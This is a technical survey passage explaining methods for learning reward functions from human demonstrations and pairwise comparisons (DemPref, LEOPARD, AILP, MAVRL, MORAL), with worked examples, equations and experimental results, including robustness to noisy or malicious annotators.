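Reward-rational choice, the framework of Jeon and colleagues, treats every piece of feedback as a noisy choice that depends on the same reward. If the choices are independent once the reward is given, their probabilities multiply. For a demonstration $\tau_D$ and a comparison in which $\tau_1$ beat $\tau_2$, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(r\mid\text{data}) \;\propto\; P(r)\cdot\frac{\exp(\beta_D\, r(\tau_D))}{\sum_{\tau\in\Xi}\exp(\beta_D\, r(\tau))}\cdot\frac{\exp(\beta_C\, r(\tau_1))}{\exp(\beta_C\, r(\tau_1))+\exp(\beta_C\, r(\tau_2))}$$

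where P(r) is the prior, Ξ is the set of all possible trajectories, and the demonstrator and the annotator have their own rationality coefficients.

Suppose the weight on packages is 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, each equally likely at first. A demonstrator takes route B (4 packages, 3 people helped). An annotator then prefers a trajectory with 3 packages and 1 person helped over one with 1 package and 3 people helped. With $\beta_C = 1$, the belief about the weight changes as follows.

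| Weight on packages | After the demonstration, β_D = 1 | After both, β_D = 1 | After both, β_D = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 30% | 19% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 39% | 85% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 42% | 10% |

If the designer assumes a careless demonstrator, the comparison determines the result and 0.7 ranks highest. If the designer assumes a careful one, the demonstration determines it and 0.5 ranks highest by a wide margin. The two coefficients therefore control how much each kind of data counts, even though the formula has no explicit setting for this.

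The denominator for a comparison has only two terms, but the denominator for a demonstration is Z, the sum from maximum-entropy fitting. For a robot that chooses among four moves 50 times, Z has about 10³⁰ terms, and the computer must recalculate it for every reward it considers. Jeon and colleagues list several approximations from earlier work, such as sampling some of the trajectories or fitting a simple curve around the demonstrated trajectory. The methods below differ largely in how they avoid computing this sum in full.

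### Demonstrations for the policy, comparisons for the reward

One way round it is to keep the demonstrations out of the reward estimate. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, used them to give the agent a head start:

1. Train a policy to imitate the demonstrations, and record what it does.
2. Ask an annotator to compare pairs of short clips from the recordings, each about 1.7 seconds long.
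3. Train a reward network on the answers, using the Bradley-Terry model.
4. Train the policy on the learned reward, collect new clips and repeat from step 2.

The demonstrations stay in the policy's training data throughout, with a penalty whenever the policy rates another action above the demonstrator's.

The head start matters because an annotator can only compare things the agent does. If a delivery robot wanders at random and never reaches a door, comparing clips of it provides no information about how it should handle packages. Comparisons also provide information slowly. Ibarz and colleagues estimate a few hundred bits per hour of a person's time.

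Experiments with the method covered nine Atari games. In most runs, a program with access to the true game score replaced the human annotator and answered up to 6,800 comparisons. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, two games that need a lot of exploration, agents that learned from comparisons alone made no progress. In Q\*bert, demonstrations plus 1,100 comparisons produced a better agent than 6,800 comparisons alone. Adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score. Even a fifth of the demonstrations, often a single episode, helped a lot.

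Demonstrations hurt performance in Enduro, a racing game that the demonstrator played rather badly. In Private Eye, training on comparisons made the agent much worse than imitation alone. An optional step prevented most of that damage by pairing clips from the early policy with clips from the demonstrations and recording the demonstration as the winner each time. These automatic labels bring the demonstrations into the reward estimate as ordinary comparisons with two-term denominators.

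### Demonstrations as a prior

Physical robots cannot play millions of practice games, so Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, assumed a simpler reward, a weighted sum of known features. Their method, DemPref, starts with all weight vectors of length at most 1 equally likely. After a demonstration, the belief becomes

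$$P(\mathbf{w}\mid\tau_D)\;\propto\;\exp\big(\beta_D\,\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{f}(\tau_D)\big)$$

where $\mathbf{f}(\tau_D)$ holds the features summed along the demonstration. Comparisons then refine this belief through Bayes' rule.

The formula drops the troublesome sum even though the sum depends on $\mathbf{w}$, so the result can be misleading. Suppose route B is 4 km long and the other routes are 6 km. Someone who takes B probably dislikes distance, but the shortened formula makes a positive weight on distance more likely, because B's length is greater than zero and the formula no longer compares it with the alternatives. DemPref therefore relies on the later comparisons to both correct and sharpen its prior.

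Palan and colleagues argue for taking demonstrations first. A demonstration provides a lot of information, but it is inaccurate, partly because robot arms are hard to steer and partly because people may not want a robot to behave as they do. The paper cites a finding that people want self-driving cars to drive less aggressively than they drive themselves. Comparisons are more accurate but provide little information each, so they are slow to find the right region of weights and work quickly only once they are inside it. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), Bıyık, Losey and colleagues keep the same order and develop the argument into a method for deciding when the robot should use each source.

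For a fixed set of data, Bayes' rule gives the same belief about the reward whether demonstrations or comparisons are processed first. But starting with demonstrations helps when the system chooses its comparisons as it goes, because a better belief lets it choose better comparisons.

Palan and colleagues tested this on a simulated car, a lunar lander and a robot arm, where the true reward weights were known. They measured how closely the estimated weights matched the true ones in direction. A version without demonstrations needed 30 comparisons for the car, 35 for the lander and 20 for the arm to match the accuracy DemPref reached with one demonstration and 10 comparisons.

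More demonstrations did not always help. On the arm, three demonstrations gave worse results than one, though still better than none. Palan and colleagues attribute this to the demonstrations' low quality, since this task is harder to demonstrate. The Bayesian update treats each demonstration as independent evidence, so three demonstrations with similar errors make the system confident in a wrong reward estimate, which the comparisons then have to correct.

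### Choosing which comparison to ask for

Active query selection means picking the pair of trajectories whose comparison would teach the system most. MORAL also selects its comparisons actively. DemPref uses volume removal, which looks for the pair that cuts away as much of the belief as possible whichever answer the annotator gives:

$$\max_{\tau_1,\tau_2}\;\min\big\{\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w}}[1-P(\tau_1\succ\tau_2\mid\mathbf{w})],\;\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w}}[1-P(\tau_2\succ\tau_1\mid\mathbf{w})]\big\}$$

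The two expectations add up to 1, so the best possible score is 0.5. With the exact Bradley-Terry formula, a pair of identical trajectories reaches that score, because the annotator is equally likely to choose either one. Palan and colleagues avoid this with an approximation that assigns probability 1 to the annotator choosing the better trajectory and makes the probability of choosing the worse one fall exponentially with the gap between them.

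Information gain is an alternative that avoids the problem without an approximation. It measures how much an answer q would reduce uncertainty about the weights on average:

$$I(\mathbf{w};q)=H(\mathbf{w})-\mathbb{E}_q\big[H(\mathbf{w}\mid q)\big]$$

where H is entropy in bits. It is high when the system cannot predict the answer but the annotator can give it reliably. That is why it tends to produce questions that people find easy, which Bıyık and colleagues were also after. Suppose the weight on packages is either 0.45 or 0.55, with equal probability, and β is 1.

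| Pair shown to the annotator | Volume removed, exact | Volume removed, approximate | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical trajectories | 0.5 | 0 | 0 bits |
| 3 packages and 1 person, against 1 package and 3 people | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.007 bits |
| Route A, against route C | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.044 bits |

Exact volume removal does not distinguish between the three pairs. The approximation and information gain both favour A against C, which is about six times as informative as the pair above it. In both of those pairs, the options have equal reward at a weight of 0.5, but A and C differ more, so the annotator's answer is less random.

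A good pair of trajectories to compare is hard to find when the robot has many joints, and the search can settle on two useless ones. Palan and colleagues therefore added an option that includes the demonstration in the first question. The annotator ranks it against two new trajectories, and the highest-ranked of the three carries over to the next question. On the car task with a poor demonstration, the method needed 10 questions with this option to reach an accuracy that took well over 25 without it.

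Fifteen people then tried DemPref, without that option, on a real robot arm. Each trained the arm once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. These amounts had worked about equally well for a simulated user. Significantly more people preferred the robot trained on both kinds of data. The robot trained only on demonstrations often didn't reach for its goal, because its learned reward put too much weight on avoiding a nearby obstacle. But people did not find DemPref easier to use, and several complained about waiting roughly 45 seconds for each question.

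Selecting comparisons carefully does not always help. Ibarz and colleagues chose clips by the disagreement among several reward networks, and this did no better than choosing at random. One likely reason is that disagreement among a few networks measures uncertainty much less accurately than an explicit probability distribution over a handful of weights. Random selection can still be very wasteful. In small grid-world tests in *Iterative Cost Learning from Different Types of Human Feedback*, Arenz and Neumann gave their method ten thousand random comparisons, and only about 60 affected the final reward.

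### Targeted questions about what the demonstrator neglected

A prior built from demonstrations contains their mistakes, and people rarely attend to everything at once. Someone demonstrating how to carry a mug of coffee might keep it away from the laptop but forget about a person nearby. The system then starts out fairly confident that distance from people does not matter, and it has to use its first comparison questions to correct that belief.

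Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, repair the prior before asking anything. They take over an earlier method that sorts features into three groups, using the variance in the demonstrations to find neglected features and a language model to find irrelevant ones. They then fit a normal distribution to the belief about the weights and edit it:

- For features that the demonstrator handled well, they keep the estimates.
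- For neglected features, they make the distribution flat, so that only comparisons determine the weights.
- For irrelevant features, they push the weights towards zero.

Almost all the uncertainty now lies in the neglected features, so the unmodified information gain rule selects questions about them. The robot can also tell the annotator which feature to focus on. The annotator model then has a separate β for each feature, set to zero for features the annotator should ignore.

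In simulations of a robot arm carrying objects over a cluttered surface, the edited prior gave 13.0% more true reward than standard active learning after five questions and 11.3% more after ten, averaged over 20 settings. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in one setting. A version that only pushed irrelevant weights towards zero did better than standard active learning but worse than the edited prior, so most of the remaining benefit comes from discarding what the demonstrations wrongly implied about neglected features.

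In simulation, telling the annotator which feature to focus on helped early on, but when there was only one neglected feature, results peaked after a few questions and then declined. An annotator who considers only distance from people doesn't reveal how to weigh it against distance from the laptop, which is the information a multi-objective method needs most. One participant in the user study noticed the same problem and was unsure how much to prioritize the feature over the others.

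That study had 12 participants. Both the edited prior and the explanations significantly improved the learned reward, and together they helped more than their separate effects would predict. However, Merker and colleagues gave the system the correct list of neglected features, so the study did not test the sorting step, which is the most likely to fail. In simulation, when the sorting wrongly marked a well-handled feature as neglected, the system discarded a good estimate and began with a worse one.

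### Learning from both at once

When a neural network learns from demonstrations first and comparisons afterwards, the second stage can erase what it learned in the first. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025) raise this objection to sequential training in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*. Joint methods keep both kinds of data in the objective throughout training.

Arenz and Neumann proposed an early method that adds comparisons to maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning as constraints. It looks for the reward that best explains the demonstrations while scoring every preferred trajectory at least as high as the alternative. If the annotator gets even one comparison wrong, the constraints can rule out the true reward.

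Adding comparisons to adversarial imitation learning, the family that includes AIRL and GAIL, is awkward because the discriminator's score changes with the policy. Once the policy matches the expert, a standard discriminator scores every action the same, so the score cannot explain why an annotator prefers one trajectory to another. *Adversarial Imitation Learning with Preferences*, by Taranovic, Kupcsik and colleagues, solves this by adding the policy's own log-probability back in. The discriminator network φ estimates log π(a|s) − log q(a|s), where q is the expert's policy, and the reward for judging comparisons is

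$$r(s,a)=\log\pi(a\mid s)-\varphi(s,a)\approx\log q(a\mid s)$$

This reward stays the same while the policy changes, as long as φ is accurate. The network trains on a classification loss for the demonstrations plus α times a loss for the comparisons. The comparison loss penalises the network only when its predicted returns contradict the annotator's preferences.

The method, AILP, learned six simulated manipulation tasks, with a program answering the comparisons. The two kinds of data can complement each other well. On the window-opening task, the agent succeeded in 7% of attempts with only one imperfect demonstration, taken from a partly trained policy, and in 8% with only comparisons, added one every 5,000 steps. With both, it succeeded in 75%. But someone has to choose α. At 0.1, the agent performed about as well as it did without comparisons, and at 100, about as well as it did without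 demonstrations.

### LEOPARD: demonstrations as rankings

Brown and colleagues return to the sum over all trajectories and replace it with a sum over trajectories that the system has actually recorded. Their method, LEOPARD, turns all feedback into partial orderings, which are rankings that may leave some pairs unranked. It treats each item in an ordering as a choice from a set that contains the item itself and everything ranked below it:

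$$P(<_j\,\mid\tau_i)=\frac{\exp(\beta_j R(\tau_i))}{\exp(\beta_j R(\tau_i))+\sum_{\tau_k<_j\tau_i}\exp(\beta_j R(\tau_k))}$$

Here $<_j$ is the j-th ordering, and R is the learned return. The full likelihood multiplies these terms over all trajectories and orderings. A comparison is an ordering of two items, for which the model reduces to Bradley-Terry. A good demonstration ranks above everything the agent has done, and a demonstration of failure ranks below it. If the demonstrator also ranks the demonstrations against each other, the likelihood includes those rankings too.

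Suppose someone demonstrates route B, and the agent has so far tried only route C. The likelihood then favours rewards under which B beats C, which are those with a weight above 0.4 on packages. If the agent then tries route A, that trip is added to the pool and ranked below B, and the likelihood now favours weights between 0.4 and 0.6. The agent's own attempts gradually supply the alternatives that the full formula would have included from the start. The drawback is that LEOPARD ranks the demonstration above the agent's behaviour even when the agent performs as well as the demonstrator or better.

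The learned reward is a neural network trained to minimize the negative log-likelihood plus a term that discourages sudden jumps in reward. Brown and colleagues prove that if the negative log-likelihood falls below log 2, the learned reward agrees with every ranking in the data.

LEOPARD was tested against two baselines in four simulated environments, with 16 random seeds each: a two-legged runner (Half Cheetah), a four-legged robot (Ant), a spacecraft (Lunar Lander) and a grid with a cliff (Cliff Walking). One baseline learned first from demonstrations, using a neural version of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, and then from comparisons. The other was AILP without its pretraining and query selection. The table gives the final true reward.

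| Data | Half Cheetah | Cliff Walking | Lunar Lander | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEOPARD, comparisons only | 4,960 | −252 | −163 | 1,510 |
| LEOPARD, demonstrations only | 5,020 | 580 | −34 | 3,000 |
| LEOPARD, half of each | 5,650 | 670 | −140 | 2,630 |
| Best baseline, half of each | 1,540 | 1 | −684 | 150 |

LEOPARD beat both baselines by a wide margin in every environment when it had both demonstrations and comparisons. The experiments somewhat favoured LEOPARD, because Brown and colleagues chose an amount of data at which it did moderately well, and their simulated annotator made errors exactly as the Bradley-Terry model assumes.

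The evidence for mixing demonstrations with comparisons is weaker. Demonstrations alone gave the best results on Lunar Lander and Ant, though the gap on Ant is only about the size of the standard errors. On Lunar Lander it is nearly twice the combined standard error. The mixed runs had half as many demonstrations and half as many comparisons, so they test whether comparisons can replace demonstrations, not whether adding comparisons to a full set of demonstrations would help. Adding failed demonstrations to good ones had equally unpredictable effects, raising the score on Cliff Walking from 580 to 883 but cutting it on Half Cheetah from 5,020 to 2,870.

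### MAVRL: one belief from four kinds of feedback

Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, go back to multiplying likelihoods and make the calculation feasible for neural networks. Instead of treating a demonstration as one choice among all trajectories, they treat it as a series of choices among actions:

$$P(\tau\mid r)=\prod_{(s,a)\in\tau}\frac{\exp(\beta\,Q^*(s,a))}{\sum_b\exp(\beta\,Q^*(s,b))}$$

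$Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. With four possible moves, each denominator has four terms. The drawback is that the method requires $Q^*$, which depends on the unknown reward, so it trains a second network to estimate $Q^*$.

Besides demonstrations and comparisons, MAVRL learns from ratings on a scale of 1 to 5 and from stops, in which a supervisor interrupts the agent. It assumes that people rate by dividing the range of returns into five bands, which need not be equally wide, and that a supervisor is more likely to interrupt as the agent's recent mistakes add up.

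Exact Bayesian inference over neural-network rewards is out of reach, so MAVRL uses amortised variational inference. Variational inference replaces the true posterior with a simpler distribution and adjusts it to fit as closely as possible. "Amortised" means that one network produces this distribution for every state and action, here as a mean and a variance. Training maximises

$$\sum_m\mathbb{E}_{r\sim q}\big[\log p_m(\mathcal{D}_m\mid r,Q)\big]-\lambda_{\text{KL}}\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)+\lambda_{\text{TD}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{TD}}$$

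The sum increases as the distribution q better explains each kind of feedback m. The KL term keeps q close to the prior p, and the last term keeps the estimated returns Q consistent with the rewards. As with the product of likelihoods above, there is no separate weight to set for each kind of feedback.

The table shows the average true return over 10 runs in three grid worlds and three standard control tasks. A random policy scores 0, and a policy trained on the true reward scores about 100.

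| Task | Comparisons | Demonstrations | Ratings | Stops | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 59 | 80 | 41 | 84 | 100 |
| Grid with sparse rewards | 80 | 95 | 59 | 90 | 100 |
| Grid with a trap | 78 | 47 | 60 | 46 | 95 |
| Acrobot | 74 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 98 |
| CartPole | 92 | 97 | 100 | 97 | 100 |
| Lunar Lander | 48 | 116 | 57 | 69 | 94 |

Using all four kinds of feedback together worked best in every grid. Training separate rewards and averaging them did far worse, scoring 55 on the cliff grid and 47 on the trap grid. On Lunar Lander, demonstrations alone worked best, as they did for LEOPARD.

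The runs with all four kinds of feedback also had more data in total. When Baur and colleagues fixed the total amount, much of the advantage in the grids disappeared. With a total of 64 pieces of feedback, the four kinds together scored 53 on the sparse grid and 46 on the trap grid, while comparisons alone scored 70 and 75. Some pairs of feedback types still did well, and the full mixture remained among the best on the control tasks. Adding other kinds of feedback to existing data therefore seems to help, but dividing a small fixed amount among too many kinds can hurt.

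### When the assumed noise is wrong

A wrong rationality coefficient gives a source too much or too little influence on the reward estimate. Baur and colleagues tested this in the grid worlds. They generated almost random comparisons (β = 0.01) and very noisy demonstrations (β = 0.1), but set MAVRL's coefficients for fairly reliable comparisons (β = 5) and near-perfect demonstrations (β = 10). They also corrupted the ratings and the stops.

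When the system learned from only one kind of feedback, corrupting that feedback sharply lowered most scores. On the sparse grid, the score fell from 95 to 10 with demonstrations alone and from 80 to 20 with comparisons alone. With all four kinds, the system kept at least 90% of its usual score on the cliff and sparse grids when comparisons, ratings or stops were corrupted. But corrupted demonstrations cut the score from 100 to 38 on the cliff grid and to 50 on the sparse grid, about as much as corrupting all four sources at once.

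In the grid tests, a single demonstration outweighed 64 comparisons, 64 ratings and 256 stops combined. The route example suggests how this can happen. Suppose a demonstrator picks a route at random and takes A, while the system assumes β = 10. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a weight of 0.7 on packages over a weight of 0.5 rise by a factor of about 149. If the system assumes β = 1 for comparisons, each answer in favour of the trajectory with 1 package and 3 people shifts the odds back by a factor of only 1.6, so it takes eleven such answers in a row to cancel one random trip. MAVRL's demonstrations make the imbalance worse because they contain many steps, and the system treats each step as another deliberate choice.

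A designer can guard against this by assuming a lower β for demonstrations, but then good demonstrations also count for less. Baur and colleagues suggest that the system could instead estimate the noise levels along with the reward. Their experiments used simulated feedback with known noise levels.

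## How does a complete multi-objective pipeline work?

In MAVRL, one bad demonstration could outweigh dozens of comparisons. This cannot happen in MORAL (multi-objective reinforced active learning), because demonstrations determine its reward functions and comparisons determine only the weights on those functions. Peschl and colleagues designed MORAL for social norms, such as helping people or not breaking things, which people follow every day but would struggle to write down as a reward.

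### Building the reward vector

MORAL starts by running AIRL once on each expert's demonstrations. Each run produces a reward function and an imitation policy that behaves roughly like the expert. If part of the task is easy to specify, the designer can add a handwritten reward to the vector of learned rewards. For example, a handwritten reward could give a delivery robot one point per package, while the robot learns how to treat people from demonstrations.

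The learned rewards come out on arbitrary scales. Peschl (2021), in *Aligning AI with Human Norms*, the master's thesis in which MORAL first appeared, found that AIRL could return very different reward functions from one run to the next, even on the same task. MORAL therefore divides each learned reward by the size of the return that its own imitation policy collects:

$$\tilde r_i(s,a)=\frac{r_i(s,a)}{|J_i(\pi_i)|}$$

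where $J_i(\pi_i)$ is the average return of expert i's imitation policy under expert i's reward. This costs almost nothing, because AIRL has already trained the policy.

The courier's recovered reward gives routes A, B and C scores of 4.8, 3.8 and 1.8, and the helper's gives them 1.2, 3.2 and 4.2. If the courier's imitation policy always takes A and the helper's always takes C, MORAL divides the courier's scores by 4.8 and the helper's by 4.2. Each expert's favourite route is then worth 1, and route B is worth 0.79 to the courier and 0.76 to the helper. These values would be the same if the courier's AIRL run had produced scores ten times as large.

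The division does not correct for a constant added to every reward, and AIRL cannot rule out such a constant. Suppose the courier's reward came out 95.2 points higher on every route, at 100, 99 and 97. It would express the same preferences, but after the division the routes would be worth 1, 0.99 and 0.97, and the courier's reward would have almost no influence on the choice between them. The formula also applies only to learned rewards, so the designer still has to choose a sensible scale for a handwritten one.

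### Updating the weights

Before the first comparison, MORAL assigns equal probability to all weight vectors with no negative entries and a length of at most 1. With two rewards, these vectors fill a quarter of a disc, and the average weight on each reward is about 0.42. The weights do not have to add up to 1, so the vector's length serves as the rationality coefficient β.

To illustrate one update with a simpler prior, suppose the weight on packages is 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6, each equally likely, and the rest of the weight is on people. As before, the annotator prefers the trajectory with 3 packages and 1 person helped to the one with 1 package and 3 people helped. With weight w on packages, the first trajectory's reward minus the second's is 4w − 2. The Bradley-Terry model converts this difference into the probability that the annotator gives this answer. Multiplying that probability by the prior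 for each weight, then rescaling the three results to sum to 1, gives the new belief.

| Weight on packages | Before | Probability of this answer | After | After, with rewards × 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.59 |

The average weight on packages rises from 0.50 to 0.51. If every reward is five times as large, the same answer raises it to 0.55. The answer then counts as much stronger evidence, exactly as if β were 5, even though the annotator is no more reliable.

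Larger rewards also make mistakes harder to undo. If the annotator misclicks and then gives the opposite answer, the belief at the original scale returns almost to where it began. At five times the scale, it ends at 0.23, 0.54 and 0.23, because under the model two contradictory answers are most likely when the annotator is nearly indifferent between the trajectories. At fifty times the scale, the first answer alone reduces the probability of 0.4 to about one in 700 million.

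Scale has a different effect when only one reward is too large. If the reward for packages is ten times too large, the weight on people must be ten times the weight on packages to represent an annotator who cares equally about both. MORAL's prior puts only about 6% probability on a ratio that high or higher, so the system starts out strongly biased towards packages.

Normalisation reduces both problems, but it also fixes how quickly the system learns from answers, and that speed may not suit a particular annotator. Peschl suggests multiplying all the normalised rewards by an adjustable constant. A small constant makes the system more tolerant of mistakes, but it then needs more comparisons.

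### The training loop

Once it has a reward vector and a prior, MORAL repeats the following steps:

1. Draw a sample of plausible weight vectors from the current belief, using a random walk that spends more time at likelier vectors (Markov chain Monte Carlo).
2. Average the sample and use the average weights to turn the reward vector into a single reward.
3. Train the policy on this reward for a while with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy.
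4. During training, repeatedly pick two of the policy's recent trajectories at random and score the pair by volume removal. Keep the best pair so far.
5. Show that pair to the annotator and add the answer to the data.

The reward functions never change during this loop. Averaging the weights in step 2 gives the same reward as averaging over all the plausible rewards, because the score is linear in the weights.

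Searching every possible pair of trajectories would take far too long, so step 4 uses trajectories that PPO has to generate anyway. If the policy converges early on one behavior, these trajectories become similar and comparing them yields little information. MORAL therefore rewards randomness in the policy during training, and Peschl and colleagues suggest a separate exploration policy for tasks where useful events are rare.

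For the sampling in step 1, Peschl replaces the Bradley-Terry formula with min(1, exp(**w**·Δ)), where Δ is the difference between the two trajectories' reward vectors. A weight then loses probability only if it predicts the opposite answer. In the example above, the belief would become 0.25, 0.37 and 0.37. If step 4 uses the same formula, two identical trajectories score zero instead of the top score they get under exact volume removal.

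### Why the trained policy is a compromise

Peschl and colleagues prove that training on a weighted sum of rewards brings the policy as close as possible to all the experts at once, in a specific sense of "close". Let $p_i$ be expert i's maximum-entropy distribution, which makes a trajectory more likely the higher its return under $r_i$. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the policy's distribution to the expert's is

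$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,p_i)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi(\tau)-\log p_i(\tau)\big]$$

It is zero when the two distributions agree, and large when the policy often does things that the expert would almost never do.

Both logarithms contain the same terms for the starting state and for chance events in the environment, so these cancel. What remains is the policy's choice of actions, the expert's reward and the expert's normalising constant $Z_i$:

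$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,p_i)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)-r_i(s_t,a_t)\Big]+\log Z_i$$

Now multiply by the weight $w_i$ and add up over the experts. If the weights sum to 1, this gives

$$\sum_i w_i\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,p_i)=-\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}(s_t,a_t)-\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]+\sum_i w_i\log Z_i$$

The last sum does not depend on the policy. As the theorem states, the policy that minimises the left side therefore maximises the expectation on the right, which is the weighted reward plus a bonus for randomness (the −log π term).

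If actions have fixed outcomes, the best policy from a given starting state assigns each trajectory the weighted geometric mean of the experts' probabilities, rescaled so that the results add up to 1. With equal weights on the courier and the helper, this means multiplying their two probabilities, taking the square root, and then rescaling.

| Route | Courier | Helper | Pooled demonstrations | Geometric average |
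|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71% | 4% | 37% | 27% |
| B | 26% | 26% | 26% | 45% |
| C | 4% | 71% | 37% | 27% |

Pooling the demonstrations takes the ordinary average of the two experts' route probabilities, which makes B the least likely route. The geometric average makes B the most likely, because it gives a low score to any route that either expert is very unlikely to take.

Peschl uses the same property to prove a safety result. If every expert gives some set of trajectories a low enough probability, the combined policy will rarely produce them, whatever the weights. For example, if both experts give a vase-smashing route a probability of 0.001, the combined policy with equal weights takes it about 0.2% of the time. Peschl treats this as an approximate justification, because it is hard to check that the learned distributions assign low enough probabilities in every dangerous part of a large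 environment.

The theorem describes the idea behind MORAL better than it describes an actual run. MORAL's weights need not sum to 1, and normalisation rescales the rewards that AIRL fitted to the experts. Both change how random the best policy is, and normalisation also changes each expert's effective share. A run may also include a handwritten reward, which does not come from an expert. In that case, Peschl and colleagues interpret the learned rewards as a force that pulls the policy towards the experts while it pursues the handwritten goal.

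Peschl also relates the method to a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. In this setting, the theorem means that every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of the experts' rewards, provided the set of achievable outcomes is convex. When the set is not convex, MORAL misses options like route D, which is Pareto-optimal but is not the best route under any weights.

### Emergency: one expert and a handwritten goal

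Peschl and colleagues tested MORAL in two simulated grid worlds. In one, called Emergency, the agent shares a 6-by-6 grid with six lost people and has 75 steps to escort them out and fight a fire. A handwritten reward gives the agent 0.1 for each step it spends at a fire extinguisher in the corner. The agent had to learn the value of saving people, using 50 demonstrations by a program trained to save as many as possible.

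Another program served as the annotator. It always preferred the trajectory that saved more people and broke ties by choosing the one that spent more time at the extinguisher. The baseline was Christiano and colleagues' method for learning from human preferences, which trains a single reward network only on comparisons.

| | MORAL | Comparisons only |
|---|---|---|
| People saved, out of 6 | 5.76 | 5.62 |
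| Steps on the fire task | 40.1 | 12.3 |
| Comparisons | 25 | 1,000 |
| Demonstrations | 50 | 0 |
| Handwritten fire reward | Yes | No |
| Steps of experience | 6 million | 12 million |

The difference in people saved is about as large as the variation between runs, but the difference on the fire task is far larger. MORAL first learned to save people and then to spend time at the extinguisher, in line with the annotator's priorities. With 10 comparisons it still saved nearly everyone but spent less time at the extinguisher, and with 5 it did little besides save people.

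Peschl and colleagues attribute the baseline's poor result on the fire task to its single reward network, which may lose what it has learned about the fire as it learns more about saving people. But the bottom half of the table suggests a simpler explanation, which is that MORAL was given a ready-made fire reward, while the baseline could learn about the fire only from comparisons in which both trajectories saved the same number of people. Peschl says readers should interpret the comparison with care for this reason, and expects the baseline to do better when norms unfold over long periods and there are enough comparisons.

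Giving the baseline the same fire reward would have made the test fairer. Peschl and colleagues plausibly argue that a fixed reward is hard to combine with a network whose outputs keep changing, but they do not report trying to combine them. The experiment therefore shows that 25 comparisons are enough to balance two rewards the system already has, but not that MORAL learns rewards from people 40 times as efficiently as the baseline.

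The thesis also tests the effect of scale on this task by multiplying the fire reward by ten without normalising the learned reward. The results then varied much more between runs. MORAL performed better when it selected comparisons by volume removal than when it chose them at random. With large rewards, a few early answers can make some weights so improbable that the random walk never visits them again, even if those answers were mistaken.

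### Delivery: two experts who disagree

Delivery is a 16-by-16 grid with 12 delivery points, 12 people who need help, 12 dirty tiles and 8 vases, which break if the agent steps on them. An episode lasts only 50 steps, so the agent cannot do everything. A handwritten reward gives one point per delivery. Two expert programs each supplied 1,000 demonstrations. One helps people, the other cleans tiles, and both avoid the vases.

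The simulated annotator had a target ratio of deliveries, help and cleaning, and chose whichever trajectory came closer to it, as measured by KL divergence. Peschl and colleagues trained a separate agent for every ratio that can be made from the numbers 1, 2 and 3, using 25 comparisons for each. This is one comparison per 320,000 training steps, so a human annotator would spend most of the time waiting.

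Most of the resulting policies were not dominated by any other, and most came close to the requested ratio. In one run, the annotator wanted help, deliveries and cleaning in the ratio 1 to 2 to 3, and the agent averaged about 3, 5 and 7. The divergence between those two ratios is about 0.004, whereas averages of 4, 5 and 6 would have given 0.036.

An agent can match a target ratio while achieving little, since doing one task of each kind matches a 1 to 1 to 1 ratio as well as doing five of each. To test for this, Peschl compared MORAL with agents trained directly on the true rewards for helping and cleaning, in a simpler version without deliveries. MORAL's policies covered a similar range of trade-offs and achieved slightly less overall, but they broke far fewer vases, which the other agents were not trained to avoid breaking. This is good evidence that the learned rewards were accurate enough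 for the task. However, the figure of 25 comparisons doesn't include the 2,000 demonstrations used to learn those rewards.

In the full version, the agents broke more vases as the weight on deliveries rose, because the handwritten reward does not account for vases. The experts' shared caution around vases therefore carries over to the agents only when the learned rewards have enough weight.

#### Random questions and random answers

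With more than 10 comparisons, selecting them by volume removal made the average deviation from the requested ratio less than half as large as selecting them at random. With very few comparisons, random selection did better. Peschl attributes this to volume removal cutting large pieces from one side of the belief at a time. If the true weights are equal, the first cut moves the belief's average away from them, and later cuts have to bring it back.

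Random selection also stopped improving, and 50 comparisons gave worse results than 25. As the policy becomes more consistent, two randomly chosen trajectories tend to look alike, and the system draws increasingly strong conclusions from a narrow range of behaviour.

To simulate unreliable people, Peschl and colleagues replaced some answers with random ones. In Delivery, the deviation rose sharply when 10% of answers were random, and more slowly after that. Even with 30% random answers, 50 selected comparisons gave slightly better results than 50 randomly chosen comparisons with perfect answers. In Emergency, the same amount of noise had little effect on average performance but made results vary more between runs.

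A random choice between two options is right half the time, so if 30% of answers are random, only about 15% are wrong. These errors have no consistent direction, so they partly cancel out. Errors from a tired annotator who always clicks on the left, or from one who overlooks the vases, would not cancel. These experiments did not include errors of that kind.

#### An annotator who wants broken vases

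Peschl and colleagues also tested a malicious annotator, who always preferred the trajectory that broke more vases. For this test, the reward vector contained only the two learned rewards. After 25 such comparisons, the agent broke fewer vases than it had at the start of training.

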